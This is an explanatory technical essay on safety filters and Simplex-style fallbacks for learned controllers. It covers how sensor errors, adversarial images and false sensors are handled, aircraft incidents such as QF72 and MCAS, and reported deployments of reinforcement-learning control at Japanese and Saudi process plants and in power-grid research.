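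The hall exceeds its limit by exactly the thermometer's error. A larger α reduced the overshoot when the model had the wrong heating rate, but here α only changes how quickly the hall approaches 33 °C. A Simplex switch has the same weakness. With a four-minute cooling delay and a threshold of 30 °C, it would switch at a true temperature of 31 °C, and the hall would peak at 33 °C. A thermometer that reads too high is safe but wastes cooling.

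A broken thermometer can do much more damage. If its reading sticks at 25 °C, the filter never requires cooling. With the cooling off, the hall warms from 25 °C to its limit in 14 minutes and keeps getting hotter.

### When a false reading triggers the protection

A false reading can also make a protective system act when nothing is wrong. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the three units that measured the aircraft's motion and the surrounding air began sending intermittent false values for all flight parameters. Two minutes later, false spikes in the angle of attack led the flight control computers to pitch the aircraft down.

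The angle of attack is the angle at which the wings meet the air. If it gets too large, the wings stall, so lowering the nose is the right response to a high reading that is accurate. ATSB (2009) describes two uncommanded pitch-downs, and Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports 119 people injured.

The other two units worked normally, so the aircraft had enough good data, but the algorithm its computers used to process that data had a weakness. It rejected most spikes but could let one through if it came 1.2 seconds after another.

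On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly before the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing's revised version compares the two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It also limits how far MCAS can push the nose down against the pilots' inputs.

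A safety envelope that can override a controller can therefore cause an accident that the controller would not have caused. The danger depends on what the fallback does. If a thermometer wrongly reads 40 °C, a server hall gets full cooling it doesn't need, which wastes energy. If a wrong reading triggers a sudden dive, the dive itself is dangerous. Designers have to check what the fallback does to a system that is working normally, as well as whether it can recover one that is in danger.

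### Drifting sensors in a cooling plant

The cooling trials by Luo and colleagues had more ordinary sensor problems. Some sensors stuck at one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings. Others used different units from the limits engineers had written for them. Temperature sensors also drifted. When a single chiller was running, its own sensor and the one in the shared supply pipe should have shown nearly the same temperature, but sometimes they differed, and the difference changed abruptly when somebody recalibrated the chiller's sensor.

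The learned controller learned to compensate for one such difference between sensors. The water in the supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). A chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the pipe's, so with a setpoint of 45 °F, the water measured 43 °F in the pipe. The controller learned to choose 47 °F, which brought the pipe's reading to 45 °F and saved energy.

Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it satisfied the limit as written. But a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. If the pipe's sensor was reading 2 °F low, the water was at 47 °F. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor could also have made the learned correction wrong until the model had enough new data to adjust.

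The system detected many faults automatically. If a reading was missing, the system could use a recent one instead, but that reading might be out of date. In the server hall, a five-minute-old reading may be 2.5 degrees too low if the cooling has been off.

### A margin for errors of known size

In the hall, subtracting the thermometer's largest error from the limit is enough. In other plants, an error in the state can also give the filter a wrong idea of how the plant is moving and how a command will affect it. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derive a margin that covers all of these effects. Their condition is

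∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −αh(x̂),

where x̂ is the estimated state and ε is the largest possible error in it. The constants limit how much each part of the ordinary condition can change per unit of error. L₁ covers the plant's own motion, L₂ covers αh, and L₃ covers the effect of the command. With a perfect estimate, ε is zero and the ordinary barrier condition remains.

In the hall, only αh depends on the temperature, so L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is 0.1. For errors of up to one degree, the filter adds 0.1 to the minimum cooling. If the learned controller proposes no cooling, the hall now settles at 32 °C when its thermometer reads one degree low, 31 °C when it is accurate, and 30 °C when it reads one degree high. The margin reduces performance even when the thermometer is accurate.

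Because of the term L₃‖u‖, stronger commands need a larger margin. If the error is so large that the filter cannot determine which way a command will push the plant, a stronger command won't help. Each state therefore has a maximum tolerable error.

Dean and colleagues use that figure to decide where to collect training data for a vision system. In the kind of model they analyse, the error at any state is at most

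Lγ + σ/√N,

where N is the number of training examples within a distance γ of that state, L is how quickly examples become misleading with distance, and σ reflects the noise in the training data. If Lγ is 0.1 and σ is 1, keeping the error below 0.2 takes more than 100 nearby examples, and keeping it below 0.15 takes more than 400. Engineers therefore need the most data where the filter tolerates the least error, even if the plant rarely goes there. The formula covers only certain models. Dean and colleagues point out that machine-learning research usually studies average error, while a safety proof needs a limit on the error at every state.

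The researchers tested the filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. When they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured tilt (about 11 degrees, if the unit is radians), an ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, but the new one did not. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the tilt and position. The simulation is good evidence that the margin helps, but it did not fully meet the conditions of the proof. In the camera run with the new filter, the largest error was 0.201, slightly more than the assumed 0.2, and the researchers estimated the constants from a grid of sample states, which could miss a faster change between grid points.

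### Calculating the possible error for each image

Small, deliberate changes to an image can greatly alter a neural network's output, so an error limit measured on ordinary images may be far too low. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, calculate a limit while the system runs. They assume that an attacker can change each pixel only by a known maximum amount. At each control step, their filter works as follows:

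1. A verification tool computes bounds on every position the network could have estimated from an image within that distance of the one received.
2. The filter widens these bounds by the network's known error on unaltered images. The result is a box that contains the true state.
3. It checks whether the proposed command would keep the plant recoverable from every state in the box, whatever the disturbance.
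4. If not, it applies the command whose worst outcome over the box is best.

GUARDIAN analyses the network for one image at a time, so its overestimates do not build up as they do when verifying a whole control loop. It still needs a recoverable set, which Rober and colleagues compute beforehand on a grid, so the method suits only plants with few state variables.

The researchers tested GUARDIAN on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on a runway that extended 10 metres to either side of the centreline. A network estimated the aircraft's position from images of 8 by 16 pixels. Altered images caused the aircraft to leave the runway without GUARDIAN, but it stayed on with GUARDIAN running. Each step took about 32 milliseconds, within the control period of 100 milliseconds. The researchers also sampled 100,000 trajectories consistent with the uncertainty, and all stayed on the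 runway.

For about three metres of the run, the box of possible positions extended past the runway's edge. The filter ordered the sharpest right turn available, which was safe for every position in the box. The proof requires that such a command exist. If the box covered both edges of the runway, a right turn would help at one edge and do harm at the other, so the filter has to check during operation that the box is small enough. The proof also covers only plants with one command or plants that engineers can split into such parts.

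In a separate example, the plant had to stay between −1 and 1, but its sensor was much more sensitive to disturbance near the lower limit. From the sensor's formula, a measurement error of 0.1 changes the estimated state by about 0.02 near 0.95 but by about 0.4 near −0.95. A filter that assumed the same maximum error everywhere stayed unnecessarily far from the upper limit. GUARDIAN, which calculated the error at each state, let the plant approach the upper limit and kept it away from the lower one.

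Rober and colleagues also tested the filter by Dean and colleagues with the same calculated bounds. Dean's filter was more cautious than GUARDIAN. When they doubled the measurement error, it sometimes found no permitted command, while GUARDIAN still kept the plant safe. These comparisons used a plant with only one state variable, and all the tests were simulations. The guarantee no longer holds if someone changes the image by more than the assumed amount, for example by covering part of the lens.

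### Three thermometers, one of them false

Secure state reconstruction allows sensor errors of any size but assumes that at most s of the p sensors are wrong. The method compares recent readings and commands with a model of the plant, then lists every state that matches the readings of at least p − s sensors. The true state must be on the list because it matches the readings of all the working sensors. The filter accepts only commands that are safe for every state listed.

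Suppose the server hall has three thermometers, at most one of which is wrong, and they read 31, 31 and 27 °C. At least two must be right, so the hall is at 31 °C and the filter requires cooling of at least 0.4.

With only two thermometers, reading 31 and 27 °C, either could be wrong. The filter must allow for both temperatures, so it again requires 0.4. This keeps the hall safe, but if the true temperature is 27 °C, it restricts the learned controller more than necessary. A single thermometer stuck at 32 °C would make the filter require half of full cooling however cool the hall was, so the learned controller could never let the hall warm up. With three thermometers, the filter would use the other two to rule out the stuck reading.

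Disagreement between two sensors is harder to handle if the plant can fail in opposite ways. Suppose an aircraft is close to the ground, and one angle-of-attack sensor indicates a stall while the other indicates normal flight. Lowering the nose is necessary if the first sensor is right and could be fatal if the second is, so no command is safe in both cases. Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which reading to trust, which is why the revised MCAS does nothing when they disagree.

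Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) give the general rule for a system with s false sensors in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*. If engineers could remove any 2s sensors and still determine the state from the rest, exactly one state matches the data. If they could remove any s sensors but not any 2s, several states may match, but only finitely many. If they could not remove even s, infinitely many may match. Each of the hall's thermometers measures the whole state, so identifying the temperature despite s false ones takes 2s + 1 thermometers.

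Past readings can rule out some faults. If the cooling is off, the hall should warm by half a degree a minute, so the readings of a thermometer stuck at 27 °C soon disagree with the model. Two thermometers are then enough to find the true temperature. But this check misses a thermometer that is always off by one degree, because it still shows the expected warming. It also misses an attacker who uses the same model to invent a sensor's readings.

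Checking every combination of sensors takes much more computation as the number of sensors grows. There are three combinations to check when one of three thermometers is wrong, but 462 when five of 11 sensors are. Tan and colleagues reduce the computation by splitting the plant's motion into components and treating each one separately. For each component, they keep every value that enough sensors support. They then assume the worst combination of these values, even if they could not all occur together, which makes the method more cautious.

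One simulation tested the filter on an unstable plant with four state variables and 11 sensors, five of which gave false readings. Nine sensors could measure each component of the state, but as many as five of those nine could be false, so a majority vote could choose the wrong value. The filter kept every value that at least four sensors supported, which always included the true one. It kept the plant within its limits. Two slower methods that found the exact list of possible states did too, and they let the plant get closer to those limits. The proof assumes that working sensors have no noise and that the same sensors remain false throughout.

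### A drone with a falsified position

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) allows for noise up to a known maximum in every working sensor. Each possible state then becomes a small region, and the filter adds a margin to its safety condition to cover the whole region.

They applied this to a drone flying at a constant height. A drone's full motion is nonlinear, but its autopilot already makes it follow velocity commands well, so the filter uses a simple linear model in which the drone's velocity approaches the commanded velocity. The filter received two copies of each of four measurements (position and velocity in two directions) and had to tolerate a false value in any one of the eight.

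In flight tests, the drone had to stay within three metres of the centre in each direction while following a route with corners at 2.8 metres. The researchers falsified one copy of its position in four ways: holding it constant, adding noise, scaling it down, or shifting it by 1.5 metres. With an ordinary filter, the drone left the permitted area in every case except the added noise. Each time the researchers turned on the secure filter, the drone returned to safe flight. With the shifted position, it stayed farther from one side than necessary, as the example with two thermometers would suggest, because a constant shift can leave both copies plausible.

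The test was easier than a real failure in one respect. The drone carried two flight controllers with separate sensors, but the researchers duplicated the first controller's data instead of using the second's. The two copies therefore matched exactly until the attack, whereas separate sensors would have disagreed slightly all the time. The researchers left tests with independent data and physical interference for later.

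The guarantee also requires the filter to find a permitted command at every step, which Tan and colleagues say is hard to prove with noisy sensors. When the filter found none, the drone received a command to hover in place, a reasonable fallback for a small drone.

### A separate check for missed obstacles

The methods based on redundancy need several measurements of the same quantity, but a self-driving car's learned perception produces a whole scene, which is harder to duplicate. Perception Simplex checks only the most urgent part of the scene, whether there is an obstacle ahead. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends this earlier design. Sha, who helped develop the original Simplex, is a co-author.

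The check uses LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser light, and a conventional algorithm that groups the measured points into objects. An analysis of the algorithm shows that it will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. This gives the car a maximum safe speed. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The algorithm is then certain to detect an obstacle 0.6 metres high at up to 40 metres. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from 20 metres per second. For an obstacle 0.4 metres high, the distance is 20 metres and the speed falls to about 14 metres per second. The real limit is lower because the scanner and brakes take time to respond.

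Perception Simplex brakes the car to a halt if the check detects an obstacle that the learned system missed. But it cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop for a vehicle parked beside the road. To avoid this, Synergistic Simplex passes information both ways between the trusted layer and the learned system. The trusted layer reports the missed obstacle to the learned planner, which can propose a new path for the trusted layer to check before use. The trusted layer also uses lane positions from the learned system to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the accelerator for those in an adjacent lane, and ignore the rest.

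Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane positions in a driving simulator, running each case ten times. They made the learned system miss obstacles by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road.

| | Learned system alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex, lane positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
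| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

A stop ended the run, so neither design could complete the first task. The researchers tested replanning in a second simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner changed lanes early enough to avoid triggering the brakes. No test combined both directions of communication in one car. All the obstacles were stationary, which is a condition of the guarantee.

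### When the filter and the controller share their data

If a trusted layer uses learned data, one fault could make both the trusted and learned layers fail. Bansal and colleagues prove that the trusted layer can use a learned function's output without weakening the original guarantee if that function is independent of obstacle detection. The trusted layer must not use a function that supplies data to the learned obstacle detector, because one error in that function could both hide an obstacle from the detector and mislead the trusted layer's check.

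The guarantee covers a failure of obstacle detection only if lane detection still works. If both fail, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. Suppose each failure has a 50 per cent chance of causing harm if nothing stops it, and the lane error has a 50 per cent chance of misleading the trusted layer. In the researchers' model, the chance of harm is then 75 per cent for the learned system alone, 50 per cent with Perception Simplex and 62.5 per cent with Synergistic Simplex. The researchers accept this extra risk in return for fewer needless stops, and argue that a car needs correct lane positions anyway.

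But their example makes the independence assumption hard to accept. A single end-to-end network produced both the lane positions and the obstacle detections. Neither output was an input to the other, but a fault in their shared processing could corrupt both. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of systems that plan with learned predictions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that shared representations and data create "common-mode failure". The learned system and the trusted check also both used LiDAR, and because Bansal and colleagues assume that no sensor fails, their guarantee does not cover a fault in a shared scanner.

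In the server hall, sharing a thermometer is particularly harmful because an error affects the learned controller and the filter in the same direction. If the thermometer reads low, the learned controller is likely to reduce the cooling just as the filter becomes less strict. With separate thermometers, the filter could still correct the mistake.

Separate sensors help less if their faults have common causes. Suppose the learned controller's thermometer and the filter's are each wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the faults are independent, both are wrong 0.01 per cent of the time. If a tenth of each thermometer's faults come from a cause that affects both, such as a bad calibration, both are wrong about 0.11 per cent of the time. Three thermometers with the same calibration error would agree, so secure state reconstruction would accept the wrong temperature. Different types of sensor, wiring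 and calibration reduce this risk, as does comparing their readings with an independent measurement, such as the heat the water carries away.

### Accuracy, delay, redundancy and authenticity

Before relying on a safety envelope, its designers need to justify four assumptions about the readings.

| Assumption | What designers must establish | In the server hall |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The largest error a working sensor can have, including drift between calibrations | An error of up to 1 °C lowers the switching threshold by 1 °C |
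| Delay | The greatest age of a reading when the envelope uses it | A reading up to two minutes old lowers the threshold by another 1 °C |
| Redundancy | How many sensors can be false at once, and which faults could affect several together | Finding the true temperature takes three thermometers if one may be false and five if two may be |
| Authenticity | That each reading comes from the right sensor, unaltered and recent | Signed and time-stamped messages can establish this |

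A signature verifies where a message came from but not whether the reading is true, so authentication does not replace redundancy. If someone directs cold air at a thermometer, it will send a properly signed reading that is too low for the rest of the hall.

The first two assumptions fit directly into the Simplex threshold. If readings may be a minutes old and the thermometer may be wrong by ε degrees, the earlier formula for checks every Δ minutes and a cooling delay of d minutes becomes

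32 − 0.5(Δ + d + a) − ε °C.

With five-minute checks and a four-minute cooling delay, the threshold was 27.5 °C for perfect readings. It falls to 25.5 °C if readings may be two minutes old and one degree wrong. If that is too restrictive, checking every minute would raise the threshold back to 27.5 °C with the same thermometer.

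## 2022 to 2026: chemical plants, power grids and other reported deployments

Companies that run real plants with learned controllers seldom publish the delays, sensor errors and margins needed to calculate such a threshold. They usually announce the savings and mention the plant's existing safety systems in a sentence or two. Outside aircraft and data-centre cooling, one of the best-documented cases is a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan.

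### Two valves on a distillation column

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a target level, or product quality suffers. Another goal was to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible, to save steam. Rain, snow and sudden changes in air temperature kept upsetting this balance. Neither PID nor advanced process control, which uses a model of the plant to choose setpoints for PID loops, could maintain it. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

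The automation company Yokogawa (2022) reports that it and JSR, which then owned the plant, gave this job to a reinforcement-learning program. The program set the valves directly, whereas the cooling controller built by Luo and colleagues mostly chose setpoints for local controllers to reach. It ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022 without anyone having to take over, and the product was good enough to ship.

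That April JSR sold its rubber business, including the plant, to the oil company ENEOS. The business, renamed ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the program in March 2023 after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the program used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. The comparison covers only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole column may be smaller. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

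The four-year record is much better evidence than the 35-day trial. If problems occurred at random at a constant rate, 35 days without one would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to 31 a year. Four years without one lowers that limit to less than one a year. But the record may cover more than one controller. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model stayed in use after maintenance work had modified the plant, while Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says that a new and more stable version took over after a maintenance shutdown in April 2022. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. Sakura also did not define which problems count as related to the model.

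The engineers introduced the controller in stages. They trained it entirely on a simulator of the plant, then compared its choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. Next they gave it live measurements and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its commands. For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. Sha and colleagues had used a shorter version of this procedure in the 1990s, when they monitored a new program's output before letting it act.

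### What happens when operators stop the AI

Sakura's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Once the program controlled the valves directly, rule-based limits restricted its commands. The plant's alarms, emergency shutdown system and interlocks (fixed rules that block an action unless certain conditions hold) also stayed active. Operators could stop the program at any time and return to conventional control.

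These safeguards include several parts of a Simplex design. The interlocks and the shutdown system do not depend on the learned model. But a shutdown stops production, and the milder fallback is for a person to take over under conventional control. This presumably means adjusting the two valves by hand, since nobody had managed to automate them before. None of the published accounts describes an automatic switch to a controller that could keep the column producing. Yokogawa mentions planned responses to an AI malfunction but does not say what they are.

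A human fallback works only if someone recognises that the program is making a mistake. During the 35-day trial, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the program, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. Plant staff now say they learn from these moves, but faults are also harder to spot when an unfamiliar command may be either an improvement or a mistake. Operators who no longer adjust the valves every 15 minutes may also get slower at it.

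The column changes slowly, which makes these weaknesses easier to accept. Operators could once leave the valves alone for 15 minutes, so they should usually have several minutes to notice the level drifting. The program normally keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, and the staff hope to narrow this to 2 per cent. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa have not published the valve limits, a recoverable set, or how often the limits changed a command.

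### A gas plant and an oil refinery

Yokogawa (2025) reports a larger installation of the same algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learning programs together control the removal of acid gases from natural gas, a process that uses steam and a liquid called amine. The companies introduced them in three phases. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, with a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. The evaluation was still under way in October 2025, and Yokogawa does not give its length.

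Yokogawa says that it trained the programs on a simulator and connected them to the plant's control system so that they could use its existing safety functions. The company does not list those functions or say which valves or setpoints the programs can change. It also does not say whether the programs' commands are limited, or whether there is a fallback controller or an operator override. The plant may well have all the protections used at Yokkaichi, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

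A different kind of learned system runs two units at a refinery in Kawasaki, Japan. ENEOS developed it with the AI company Preferred Networks and reports that it has controlled a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023, using 363 sensors and adjusting nine valves (ENEOS, 2023). In January 2024 another version began running the unit that first separates crude oil into its components. ENEOS (2024) reports that this version uses 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves, and that it kept the unit stable when the refinery switched from one crude oil to another. ENEOS says both systems are more efficient than manual operation but gives no figures for the savings.

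Neither announcement describes any safeguards, but an earlier Japanese government document describes some that the companies planned. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) includes the ENEOS system among its cases. The design restricted the AI's output to a range safe for the equipment and kept interlocks and safety valves separate from the AI. It also required the system to report "this is an unknown field" when the plant moved outside the conditions covered in training, and to keep the rate of missed warnings below a set level.

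The document describes a detector for out-of-distribution inputs, which the published accounts of Yokkaichi and Fadhili do not mention. It does not say what should happen after a warning. The AI's commands went straight to the plant, so a warning that only appeared on a screen would protect the plant only if an operator responded. The document also predates regular operation by almost two years, so it shows what the companies intended and not necessarily what they installed.

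### Advice to coal-plant operators

In some reported deployments, the learned system only advises human operators. Su and colleagues list a system at four Chinese coal-fired power stations among real-world uses of reinforcement learning. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the system recommended settings for valves and other equipment, and human operators made the changes. At one station, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52 per cent within about an hour. Each test lasted only 60 to 90 minutes and compared the boiler with its own starting point, so other changes during that time could have affected the result.

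The human review mattered because the training did not rule out unsafe advice. The program learned to keep the expected total cost of violations below a limit l:

E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ l,

where cₜ is a combined penalty for breaking limits on load, pressure and temperature at step t, and γ is slightly below 1, so that later violations count for less. A program can satisfy this condition on average and still recommend an action that breaks a limit. The filters and switches described earlier check each command or state for this reason.

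### Seconds to respond on a power grid

A power grid gives people much less time to review a command, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. When a generator fails, the others slow down and the grid's frequency starts to fall at the rate

f₀ΔP/(2H),

where f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the lost power as a share of the generators' full output. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply that full output. In a 50 Hz grid with H = 4 seconds, losing a tenth of the power makes the frequency fall by 0.625 Hz a second. If the grid disconnects customers automatically at 49 Hz, there are 1.6 seconds to make up the loss. With half as much spinning energy, there are 0.8.

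Su and colleagues note that emergency control of a power grid can require a response within 100 to 300 milliseconds. Nobody could review a recommendation in that time. Even an automatic switch might be late, because they also note that delays in measuring, communicating and computing may make a command useless by the time it arrives. As one remedy, they suggest predicting the grid's state and storing commands near the equipment in advance. Black-Box Simplex also stores commands, but only after checking that they are permanently safe.

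A handover can also make things worse. Suppose a learned controller has responded to the failed generator by drawing power from batteries, which replace six-tenths of the loss. The frequency is now falling at 0.25 Hz a second. An alarm then triggers a switch to a conventional controller that starts with the batteries off and takes a second to bring them back, so the frequency immediately starts falling at 0.625 Hz a second again. Letting the learned controller continue might have been safer, even if its response was not the best possible. A fallback that started from the batteries' present output would avoid the sudden loss of battery power, but designers would still have to prove that it could recover from every state in which it might take over.

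Shutting down is a poor fallback for power grids, as it is for distillation columns. Stopping a column costs money, and disconnecting customers causes the blackout that the controller was supposed to prevent. Su and colleagues advise against using reinforcement learning for relay protection, which isolates faulty equipment within milliseconds, because training cannot cover every possible fault. They also recommend keeping methods based on explicit models for the main scheduling of power stations, because these give stronger assurance that the grid will stay within its limits.

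### Grid controllers that remain in simulation

For years, research on learned grid control has mostly used simulations instead of real grids. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested a voltage controller on tens of thousands of scenarios, all in a standard model with 14 connection points. Some simulations of the eastern North American grid have more than 60,000 connection points.

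*Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used operating data from the East China Grid, one of the most heavily loaded regional grids in the world. The learned controllers chose their commands in less than 20 milliseconds, fast enough for emergencies if the rest of the system also responded quickly enough. Three of them corrected every frequency problem in the tests but left power lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases. A fallback that monitored only frequency would have missed those overloads.

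Su and colleagues list deployments in gas turbines, building cooling and coal-fired boilers, but none that controls the voltage or frequency of a grid. They attribute this partly to regulators, who typically want theoretical guarantees, thorough validation and decisions that people can interpret. They recommend starting with microgrids and buildings, then moving to regional grids, and only later to critical functions such as frequency control.

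More recent work gives little sign that this has changed. *RL2Grid* (2025) is a simulation benchmark developed with grid operators. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) still calls practical deployment challenging, partly because a controller must handle rare but critical failures. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes real-world use as limited and argues that the choice of learning algorithm is not the only obstacle. Grid operators already make strategic decisions at one level while protection systems enforce physical limits at another. The paper proposes the same division for a learned controller, with a shield that checks its actions during operation.

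### What the companies have disclosed

The table compares the process plants where a learned system controlled equipment directly.

| Feature of a Simplex design | Yokkaichi column | Fadhili gas plant | Kawasaki refinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the learned controller's commands | Yes, but values not published | Not disclosed | Planned in 2021 |
| Protection independent of the learned controller | Alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown | Existing safety functions, not specified | Interlocks and safety valves, planned in 2021 |
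| Operator override | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Fallback that keeps the plant producing | Conventional control, probably with valves adjusted by hand | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Automatic switch to that fallback | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Proved recoverable set | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Record of interventions | No takeover in the first 35 days, no count since | Fewer than before, but no figures | Not disclosed |

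Most of what is known about these systems' performance comes from companies that sell them or plan to. Yokogawa markets its algorithm as a service, and ENEOS and Preferred Networks plan to sell their system to other firms. Control Global produced its article on Yokkaichi with Yokogawa's support. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), a Yokogawa vice-president says that the company checked the Yokkaichi model against the Japanese government's guidelines for reliable AI. The head of production engineering at ENEOS Materials and a Yokogawa manager who started the project had both served on the committee that drew up guidelines of this kind. Their expertise probably helped, but it does not replace an outside evaluation.

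Companies also have little reason to announce abandoned trials. Suppose 20 plants try a learned controller, and it works at 12 and fails at eight. If nine successes and one failure become public, the published success rate is 90 per cent, although the true rate is 60 per cent. The failures would also be the most useful cases for judging a safety envelope, because they would show whether the fallback took over in time.
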